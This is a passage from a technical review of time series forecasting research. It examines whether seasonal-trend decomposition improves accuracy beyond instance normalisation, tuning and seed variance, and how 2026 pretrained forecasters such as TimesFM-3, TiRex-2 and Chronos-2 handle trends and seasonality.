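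#### Separating the two effects

The cleanest way to separate the effects of decomposition and normalisation would be to train the same models with both, with neither and with each alone. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *TSGym*, came close by building models from random combinations of options for 16 aspects of the design, including the type of network, the window length and the learning rate. There were four options for normalisation (none and three methods) and four for decomposition (none, a moving average, a weighted mixture of several moving averages, and a Fourier split).

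On ETTm2, reversible instance normalisation reduced the median MSE by 72%, from 1.07 without normalisation to 0.297. Decomposition with a moving average made practically no difference, with a median of 0.381 compared with 0.380 without decomposition. Because three of the four normalisation options normalise the data, the medians for decomposition mostly describe normalised models. Decomposition could still help models without normalisation a great deal, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

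These results suggest that most of the 53% to 82% reduction came from fixing weaknesses in the baseline models. The exact share is unknown because none of these studies added instance normalisation to the same six Transformers.

#### Small gains may not come from the split

TFDNet's small gains may come from the filters in its seasonal branch rather than from decomposition, because removing the decomposition also removes those filters. Luo and colleagues built two versions of the filters. One gives each variate its own filter, and the other combines several filters that all variates share. With individual filters, the full model's average MSE was 2.3% lower on Weather, 1.4% lower on Electricity and 0.7% higher on Traffic than that of the model without decomposition. With shared filters, it was 4.2% lower on Traffic and almost the same on the other two.

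The filters are more likely than the split to explain why the two versions gain on different datasets, because both versions split the series in the same way. Individual filters should suit variates with different seasonal patterns, and shared filters should suit road sensors whose patterns are alike.

### A 10% reduction from several changes

In February 2026, Panta, Yuan and colleagues reported a more modest gain, this time over recent models, in *Revisiting the Seasonal Trend Decomposition for Enhanced Time Series Forecasting*. They argue that instance normalisation helps with the trend but not with the seasonal component. Their method therefore splits each window with a moving average and treats the parts differently. A three-layer network with instance normalisation forecasts the trend, and an existing forecaster, with its own normalisation removed, forecasts the rest.

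They tested this with four existing forecasters on Weather, Electricity, ETTm2 and ETTh2, using 96-step windows, and report an average MSE reduction of about 9.5%. The first two columns of the table show the forecasters' scores averaged over the four datasets and four horizons, and the last column shows the average percentage reduction across those 16 settings.

| Backbone | Original MSE | Modified MSE | Average reduction |
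|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.277 | 0.264 | 5% |
| TimesNet | 0.287 | 0.260 | 9% |
| PatchTST | 0.290 | 0.261 | 11% |
| DLinear | 0.352 | 0.261 | 21% |

The largest reduction can't come from introducing a decomposition, because DLinear already splits its window with a moving average. The modification gave DLinear instance normalisation for the trend and a nonlinear network to forecast it. DLinear's MSE fell most on ETTh2 at 720 steps, from 0.839 to 0.408. DLinear also did badly on that dataset without instance normalisation in Toner and Darlow's experiments.

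The modified models were also almost equally accurate, although one backbone is linear and two are Transformers. The MSEs with PatchTST and DLinear as backbones differed by at most 0.002 in each of the 16 settings. Replacing the backbone with a second copy of the small three-layer network gave an average MSE of 0.260, as good as with any of the other backbones. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the parts that all the versions share.

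On ETTm2 and Weather, the trend network may account for nearly all of the accuracy. If the moving average covers the usual 25 steps, about 90% or more of the daily wave stays in the "trend" on these datasets, so the trend network receives most of the predictable variation. The comparison lacks a control that applies the same normalised three-layer network to the whole window, without a split. If that control also scored about 0.26, the decomposition would not have improved accuracy.

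#### The baselines

The original scores may not be a fair comparison. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list iTransformer's originally published scores, which average 0.178 on Electricity and 0.258 on Weather. Panta and colleagues report the same averages for their baselines, so they probably took these scores from earlier work instead of retraining the models.

Panta and colleagues describe a split of 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing on every dataset. The usual split for Electricity and Weather is 70%, 10% and 20%, and ETT is usually split by months. If the description is accurate, the modified models were tested on a different and shorter period than the baselines. On ETTh2, the last 10% of the record is about 73 days, enough for only two non-overlapping 720-hour forecasts. The paper may list the validation and test percentages in the wrong order,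 but even then its description of the ETT split would differ from the usual one.

The short window also handicaps DLinear, which Zeng and colleagues ran with 336 steps. Luo and colleagues split ETT 60%/20%/20%, tested windows of 96 to 720 steps, and got much better results from the unmodified model. The table compares the MSEs on ETTm2.

| Horizon | DLinear, 96-step window | DLinear, windows up to 720 | Modified DLinear, 96-step window |
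|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.193 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| 192 | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.236 |
| 336 | 0.382 | 0.300 | 0.294 |
| 720 | 0.558 | 0.422 | 0.389 |

At the two shorter horizons, the unmodified DLinear with a longer window slightly outperformed the modified one. At 720 steps, the longer window still provided 80% of the improvement. The test periods may have differed, so these percentages are uncertain, but lengthening the window is a much simpler change and clearly offers a similar benefit.

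#### Do better decompositions help?

Panta and colleagues also compared the moving average with two more elaborate decompositions on Weather, ETTh2 and river levels. One was a weighted mixture of moving averages of different lengths. With the small network as backbone, the mixture lowered the average MSE by 3% on the river data and by less than 0.2% on the other two datasets. With iTransformer, it was about 1% better on the river data and ETTh2 and slightly worse on Weather.

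The other alternative puts the largest Fourier waves into the seasonal component and leaves the rest as the trend. With the small network, it was about 3% better than the moving average on Weather and the river data. But on ETTh2 with iTransformer, it nearly doubled the average MSE, from 0.373 to 0.741.

Normalisation may explain this failure too. The wave with frequency zero is the window's mean level, and the selection rule, as written, doesn't exclude it. When a window lies far above or below the training mean, its level can be the largest wave, and it then goes to the seasonal branch, which has no normalisation. The moving average avoids this problem because it always leaves the level in the trend.

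These results support Panta and colleagues' conclusion that complicated decompositions improve accuracy little more than a moving average does, but they don't show how much the moving average itself improves it.

### How large are the other sources of variation?

Comparing whole published models doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition. In Zhao and colleagues' classification, PatchTST and iTransformer use instance normalisation without decomposition, while DLinear and Autoformer use decomposition without instance normalisation. PatchTST and DLinear therefore differ in both, as well as in the type of network. Zhao and colleagues built TimeRecipe to let researchers switch each module on or off separately, and used it to run more than 10,000 experiments on over 100 model designs.

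Brigato and colleagues measured how much published rankings depend on the experimental setup. They trained more than 3,500 networks to compare five leading models on 14 datasets. For each model and dataset, they tried up to 40 combinations of settings such as window length, learning rate and network size. They then trained the model with the best combination, using three random seeds.

On ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and Weather, the best MSE of the three seeds was less than 0.4% below their average for DLinear, up to 1.6% below it for PatchTST and up to 3.7% below it for TimeMixer. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so a gap of 1.5% suggests a standard deviation of about 1.8% between seeds.

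A typical ablation compares two averages of three runs each. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.8%, the standard error of the difference is 1.8% × √(2/3), or about 1.5%. A difference at a single horizon on a single dataset would have to be at least 3%, about two standard errors, to stand out from the variation between seeds. Averaging over horizons and datasets makes smaller effects detectable, but few ablations report the spread needed to check this.

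The next table sets the effects of decomposition beside those of other changes. A negative number is an improvement.

| Change | Where | Effect on MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Adding decomposition, no instance normalisation | Six Transformers, ETTm2 | −53% to −82% |
| Adding decomposition, with instance normalisation | TFDNet, four datasets | −4.2% to +0.7% |
| Adding decomposition, models mostly normalised | TSGym, ETTm2 median | +0.3% |
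| Adding instance normalisation | TSGym, ETTm2 median | −72% |
| Tuning, including window length | DLinear, Weather, 96 steps | −15% |
| Best of three seeds instead of the average | Five tuned models, four datasets | 0% to −3.7% |

The 7% reduction in VMDNet's ablation is one of the larger reported gains for a model tested without leakage. SIGMA's 2% and FreqLite's 0.7% are well within the range that tuning can produce. FreqLite's gain was consistent, so it may be real, but effects this small give a forecaster little reason to prefer one design over another.

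#### What the benchmarks reward

Brigato and colleagues found no overall winner among the five tuned models. TimeMixer builds decomposition into every block, and its designers reported the lowest MSE in 94% of comparisons when all models had the same settings, and in 81% after tuning. In Brigato and colleagues' audit, its average rank among the five models was 3.00. It beat PatchTST on seven of the 14 datasets and iTransformer on seven, and neither of those models decomposes the series. The models differ in many other ways, so these results don't rule out a benefit from TimeMixer's decomposition, but any benefit wasn't large enough to put it ahead of well-tuned rivals.

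Small changes to the benchmark also changed the winner. When Brigato and colleagues removed one of the four horizons at a time on six of the datasets, three different models came first. Across all 14 datasets, iTransformer had a clear lead in average MSE, but almost all of it came from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings. Without that dataset, the models whose averages they compared were nearly tied. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, the 2026 version of the audit, extends the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 networks and again finds that slight changes in setup can overturn the rankings.

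Statistical tests would prevent some overstated claims. Brigato and colleagues count how many datasets each model wins and calculate how often equally good models would produce such a result. With 14 datasets, 11 wins gave a p-value of about 0.05. An ablation on four datasets can't reach that level, because even four wins out of four give a two-sided p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. Counting each horizon as a separate test would make the result look stronger than it is, since the forecasts come from the same data.

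Weak baselines can also persist from paper to paper. Abdelmalak (*How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, 2025) notes that most studies give every model the same window, usually 96 steps, often without justification. This puts models that need longer windows at a disadvantage, even though it looks fair. DLinear's MSE on Weather at 96 steps is 0.195 or 0.196 in several papers, but Brigato and colleagues got 0.168 after tuning. Panta and colleagues report 0.195 for their baseline and 0.163 for their modified version, so tuning alone would give DLinear more than 80% of that improvement.

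Even the test set may vary slightly. Luo and colleagues found that the widely used data loader from Autoformer discards the last test windows if they don't fill a complete batch. The score then depends on the batch size and can look better than it should if the discarded windows are hard to forecast. They corrected this before running their comparisons. A few missing windows can matter when small differences decide which model is considered better, and *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* describes a competition in which relative numerical improvement determines success.

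### When does decomposition help?

Decomposition is most likely to help a model that has no other way to follow the level of a series. Instance normalisation is usually a better solution, and Liang and colleagues found that it helped on all kinds of datasets. However, Zhao and colleagues mention concerns that it may interfere with short-term forecasts when a trend changes quickly, and it increased the error in Berthelier and colleagues' traffic experiment. Decomposing the series and normalising only the trend might help in such cases, but this needs a direct comparison with normalising the whole window.

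If the input window is too short to contain a weekly cycle, a forecaster should try a longer window, calendar inputs or a stored cycle like CycleNet's before a more elaborate decomposition. Any accuracy gain from a stored cycle should be compared with that of a model that takes the day of the week as an input, because that model has the same extra information without the decomposition.

The improvement depends on the forecasting model, because decomposition helps only when it supplies something the model lacks. In Panta and colleagues' experiment, the models with the highest errors before decomposition improved the most, and all four had about the same error afterward. Nonlinear networks can gain more than linear ones, particularly if each component gets its own network, but the studies here generally don't include a single network of the same total size for comparison.

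Whether decomposition helps also depends on the dataset, and there is no reliable rule yet for predicting which datasets will benefit. Liang and colleagues compared the better-performing models for each option and found that a moving average improved accuracy on ETTm1, while forecasts for ETTh1, ETTh2, Electricity and Traffic were more accurate without decomposition. Those four datasets are hourly, while ETTm1 has a value every 15 minutes. The sampling interval might explain the difference, because it affects which component of the decomposition contains the daily cycle. However, ETTm2 is also recorded every 15 minutes, and its median result showed no gain.

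In *Seasonal Decomposition-Enhanced Deep Learning Architecture for Probabilistic Forecasting*, Jin and Blanco-Encomienda (2025) added a real-time decomposition to four deep learning models. They report significant improvements in both single-value forecasts and estimated probabilities on four synthetic datasets and on crude oil prices. This suggests that decomposition can sometimes help outside the usual benchmarks, even for a price series without an obvious fixed cycle.

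In Panta and colleagues' tests on river data, the benefit mostly disappeared at longer horizons. They used water levels recorded every 15 minutes at four stations on the Comite River in Louisiana. One day ahead, or 96 steps, their modification reduced the MSE of all four backbones by 4% to 8%. At 336 steps, it improved none of them. At 720 steps, or seven and a half days, it raised the MSE by 5% for iTransformer and 9% for PatchTST, and lowered it by 2% for TimesNet. DLinear's MSE rose by 24%, from 0.269 to 0.334, but the 0.269 may be an error because it is far below the other models' scores of about 0.5. River levels a week ahead depend largely on rain that hasn't fallen yet, and splitting the past day's levels into components can't predict that rain.

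## Do large pretrained forecasters still need decomposition?

The networks in earlier sections learn from one dataset and then forecast more of it. A pretrained forecaster is a single network that has learned from a very large number of series in many fields and forecasts a new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting). As *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains, the network adapts its forecast to a new series only through the history it receives as input. None of the leading models of 2026 appears to split off a seasonal component, but at least two of them remove strong trends.

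### How a pretrained forecaster reads a series

Most of these models cut the history into patches (short stretches of consecutive values) and turn each patch into one vector. Google's TimesFM-3 and Mistral's Timestral both use patches of 32 steps. IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card* gives a length of 16 for an earlier version of its model. With hourly data, a 32-step patch isn't a whole number of days, so the evening peak returns to the same position only every third patch. The network has to learn the daily cycle from patches in which it appears at different positions.

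The models also normalise each series. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) standardises each patch with the mean and standard deviation of all values up to the patch's end, then compresses extreme values. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) does much the same, and scales future values with statistics fixed at the forecast date, so the network has to predict any later change of level. Because normalisation already handles the level, decomposition can't bring the large gains it brought to older Transformers.

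Decomposition is also less useful for bringing in information from outside the window. Timestral's final training stage used histories of 32,768 steps, or 3.7 years of hourly data, in which a weekly cycle repeats almost 200 times.

These models learn trends and seasonal patterns from their training data. The first stage of Timestral's training used only synthetic series, built by combining many kinds of trend, seasonal pattern and noise. Similar synthetic series made up 20% of the original TimesFM's training data. Real training data also contain many cycles. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) estimated that almost half of the datasets used to train two pretrained models follow cycles such as day and night or the working week.

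### Which models remove a trend?

Autoformer and its successors are exceptions to Meyer and colleagues' claim that nothing in deep forecasting models prescribes a split into level, trend and seasonality. Among pretrained models, TimesFM-3 is a partial exception. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports that the model's normalisation linearly detrends only strongly trending inputs, splitting them into a straight line and a remainder.

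TiRex-2, from the company NXAI, replaces a strongly trending series with its changes from one step to the next. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) describes this procedure in detail because its own forecaster, ci-proto, uses it as well. The software standardises the last part of the history, n steps long, and fits a straight line with slope β. It treats the series as trending if

|β| × n > τ and R² > ρ,

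where R² is the share of the variance that the line explains, and τ and ρ are fixed thresholds. A line explains well under a tenth of the variance in the invented town's four weeks of demand, because the daily and weekly cycles are much larger than the trend. Unless ρ is very low, the software would leave that series alone.

For a trending series, the network forecasts the future changes, and the software adds them one by one to the last observed value. A line that rises by 0.01 megawatts an hour becomes a constant 0.01, which is easy to forecast. But errors in the changes add up too. If each forecast change is 0.05 megawatts too high, the forecast is 2.4 megawatts too high after 48 steps. This may be why ci-proto uses the procedure only for horizons up to 48 steps.

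The other leading models seem to have no such step. Petralia and colleagues describe none in Timestral. The Red Hat Research Quarterly describes Granite PatchTST-FM as a generic Transformer with patches, a normalisation scheme and an output layer for quantiles. Meyer and colleagues' survey also presents Amazon's Chronos-2 and Datadog's Toto 2.0 as patch-based Transformers without a split. These descriptions could leave out a similar step, however, since Google's own announcement, *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), mentions normalisation but not the model's detrending.

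### Standing on GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval is a public benchmark with 97 combinations of dataset and forecasting task. It measures point forecasts by mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is a forecast's mean absolute error divided by the average error of a simple repeating forecast on the past data. The leaderboard divides each model's MASE by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season, and averages the ratios. A score below 1 is better than repeating the last season. In the invented town's example, the decomposition forecast would score 0.47 against copying the previous week.

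The scores in the table come from The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (September 2026). The comparison leaves out ensembles and models fine-tuned for the benchmark.

| Model | Parameters | Treatment of strong trends | GIFT-Eval MASE, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | Subtracts a line | 0.6668 |
| Granite PatchTST-FM | 385 million | None described | 0.6846 |
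| t0-beta | 256 million | None described | 0.6865 |
| Toto 2.0 | 2.45 billion | None described | 0.6956 |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 million | Forecasts the changes | 0.6973 |
| Chronos-2 | 120 million | None described | Outside the top five |
| Timestral | 209 million | None described | Released in October |

TimesFM-3's errors were thus about a third lower than those of a forecast that repeats the last season. On 15 October, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reported that the largest Timestral model ranked first on GIFT-Eval and two other benchmarks, TIME and fev-bench. In November, ci-proto overtook it on fev-bench, according to *Time Flies When You Parallelise*. That comparison doesn't cover GIFT-Eval.

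Models with and without trend removal have therefore both led the rankings within three months. The rankings can't show how much trend removal contributes, because the models also differ in size, training data and architecture. ci-proto's processing around the network also includes much besides trend removal, such as averaging each forecast with one for the same series turned upside down and adding calendar features when it has the dates. A direct test would switch off only the trend step in TimesFM-3 or ci-proto and rerun the benchmark.

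### What SimpleTimeBench found

An average over many datasets can hide failures on very simple series. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) using SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 artificial processes that includes straight lines, exponential growth, sine waves, square waves and random walks. There are 1,024 series per process, and for each one the forecaster receives 208 steps and predicts the next 48. They tested Chronos-2, Moirai and the original Toto, but not TimesFM-3 or Timestral.

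All three models tended to forecast too close to the historical mean. On trends and periodic signals, forecasts were on the mean's side of the true value 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, when 50% would be ideal. These percentages don't measure the size of the errors. On straight lines, Chronos-2's forecasts were on the mean's side 98% of the time, but its mean absolute error was only 1% of the error from predicting the historical mean.

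Exponential growth caused a more serious problem. The true values changed 1.9 times as much from step to step as Chronos-2's forecasts did. The forecasts were still useful, since their error was only 37% as large as the error from repeating the last value. On waves whose frequency changes over time, Chronos-2 did slightly worse than predicting the historical mean.

These failures aren't evidence that the models need decomposition. Even a perfect decomposition would leave Chronos-2 with the exponential trend to forecast, which it does poorly even when the trend is the whole series. Using a different method for the trend might help. Taking logarithms might also help, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which Chronos-2 forecasts almost perfectly. SimpleTimeBench doesn't test either remedy. It also doesn't include a process that adds a trend to a seasonal pattern, so it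 can't show whether these models have trouble separating the two.

More suitable training data can also reduce the problem. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on exponential series, several error measures improved by more than half, so normalisation doesn't make growth impossible to learn. Fine-tuning on all 28 processes together brought only small gains. The researchers suspect a limit in the architecture, but say longer training or a different training method might overcome it.

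They also compared Chronos-2 with DLinear on water levels in the Delaware River, where changes at one gauge reach another about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream gauge as an input reduced DLinear's MASE by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69, and Chronos-2's by 6%, from 7.16 to 6.74. The moving-average split probably doesn't explain DLinear's larger improvement, since DLinear is equivalent to a single linear layer. DLinear was trained on this river and could learn the delay, while Chronos-2 had to infer it from the input history.

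### Seasonal patterns that drift

Ebrahim and colleagues found a weakness of TimesFM-3 that a seasonal step might correct. They simulated 7,200 series from nine processes and forecast 12 steps ahead. One process produced monthly data with a strong, gradually changing yearly pattern. On these series, an automatically chosen ARIMA model had a MASE 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's when there were at least four years of history. Even repeating the last year was more accurate than TimesFM-3 at every length of history.

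The ARIMA software was given the 12-month period, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw series. But this doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input, its error rose in seven of eight seasonal tests.

Removing a fixed seasonal pattern would probably not help either. The Theta method does this before forecasting, and its MASE on the same process rose from 1.94 with 48 months of history to 4.16 with 200, because older years made its average pattern more outdated. ARIMA models the change from the same month a year earlier, so its seasonal pattern can change over time. A pretrained network could forecast these yearly changes too, much as TiRex-2 forecasts step-to-step changes in a trend, but Ebrahim and colleagues didn't try this.

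With only two years of history, TimesFM-3 had a 42% lower error than ARIMA. The ARIMA software never selected a seasonal model for such short series. TimesFM-3 could apparently use patterns from its training data when the series was too short to estimate them from.

### Experiments that combine the two

The obvious experiment is to split the history into components, forecast each one with the same pretrained network, and compare the summed forecasts with the network's direct forecast of the original series. Few researchers have published anything close to this, and none seem to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a separate copy of the network for each component.

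*Univariate to Multivariate* (2025) separates slow from fast variation before a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o-mini, makes the forecast. The reasoning is that such models struggle with complex patterns in raw sequences of numbers. This may be true of a model that reads numbers as text, but it is little evidence that a network trained on time series has the same difficulty.

*KALEIDO* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) forecasts with a network trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. The method detects the main periods of a series and, as TimesNet does, folds the series at each one to make several pictures. The network fills in the future part of each picture, and the method combines the results. Without retraining the network, this lowered the MSE by 6.6% compared with the published version of the same approach. On GIFT-Eval, the MASE improved by 7.4%. Detecting the periods evidently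 helps an image network, but every picture contains the whole series, so the gain doesn't come from forecasting separate components. Some of it may come from averaging several forecasts.

*MORA* (2026) works on the forecast instead of the input. It leaves the pretrained network unchanged and corrects its forecast with coarse signals about the future. This idea is related to the coarse-to-fine designs described earlier. The table shows how the correction changed the errors on ETTh1 with 512 hours of history. Negative numbers are improvements.

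| Horizon | Chronos-2, MSE | Chronos-2, MAE | TimesFM 2, MSE | TimesFM 2, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | −5.7% | +0.3% | −7.8% | −0.5% |
| 192 | −5.3% | +0.1% | −6.1% | +0.2% |
| 336 | −4.2% | +0.9% | −4.3% | +1.2% |
| 720 | −0.9% | +1.6% | +0.1% | +2.5% |

The MSE improved at the shorter horizons, but the MAE hardly changed or got worse. One possible reason is that pretrained forecasters usually give the median as their point forecast, which minimises the absolute error. Moving the forecast from the median towards the mean can lower the squared error without any better knowledge of the future. This can't be the whole explanation, because a third pretrained model, Sundial, improved on both measures, by 3.6% in MSE and 1.3% in MAE at 96 steps.

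#### Quantiles don't add up

Pretrained forecasters also make it harder to recombine the components, because most of them predict quantiles, which generally can't be added the way means can. Suppose the forecast errors of a trend and a seasonal component are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The 90th percentile of each is 1.28 above its forecast. Adding the two gives 2.56, but the correct value for the total is 1.28 × √2 = 1.81, so the sum overstates the uncertainty. Medians can also fail to add up if the errors are skewed.

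The same problem arises in ci-proto, which adds up forecast changes. For each quantile, it squares the distances from the median, adds the squares and takes the square root. For four changes with a distance of 1 each, this gives 2, whereas adding the distances would give 4. The result is correct if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Because real errors may be correlated, ci-proto then adjusts the width with two constants fitted to validation data. Subtracting a fixed line, as TimesFM-3 does, avoids the problem because adding the line back moves every quantile by the same amount. But it treats the future trend as certain, unless the network's forecast of the remainder includes that uncertainty.
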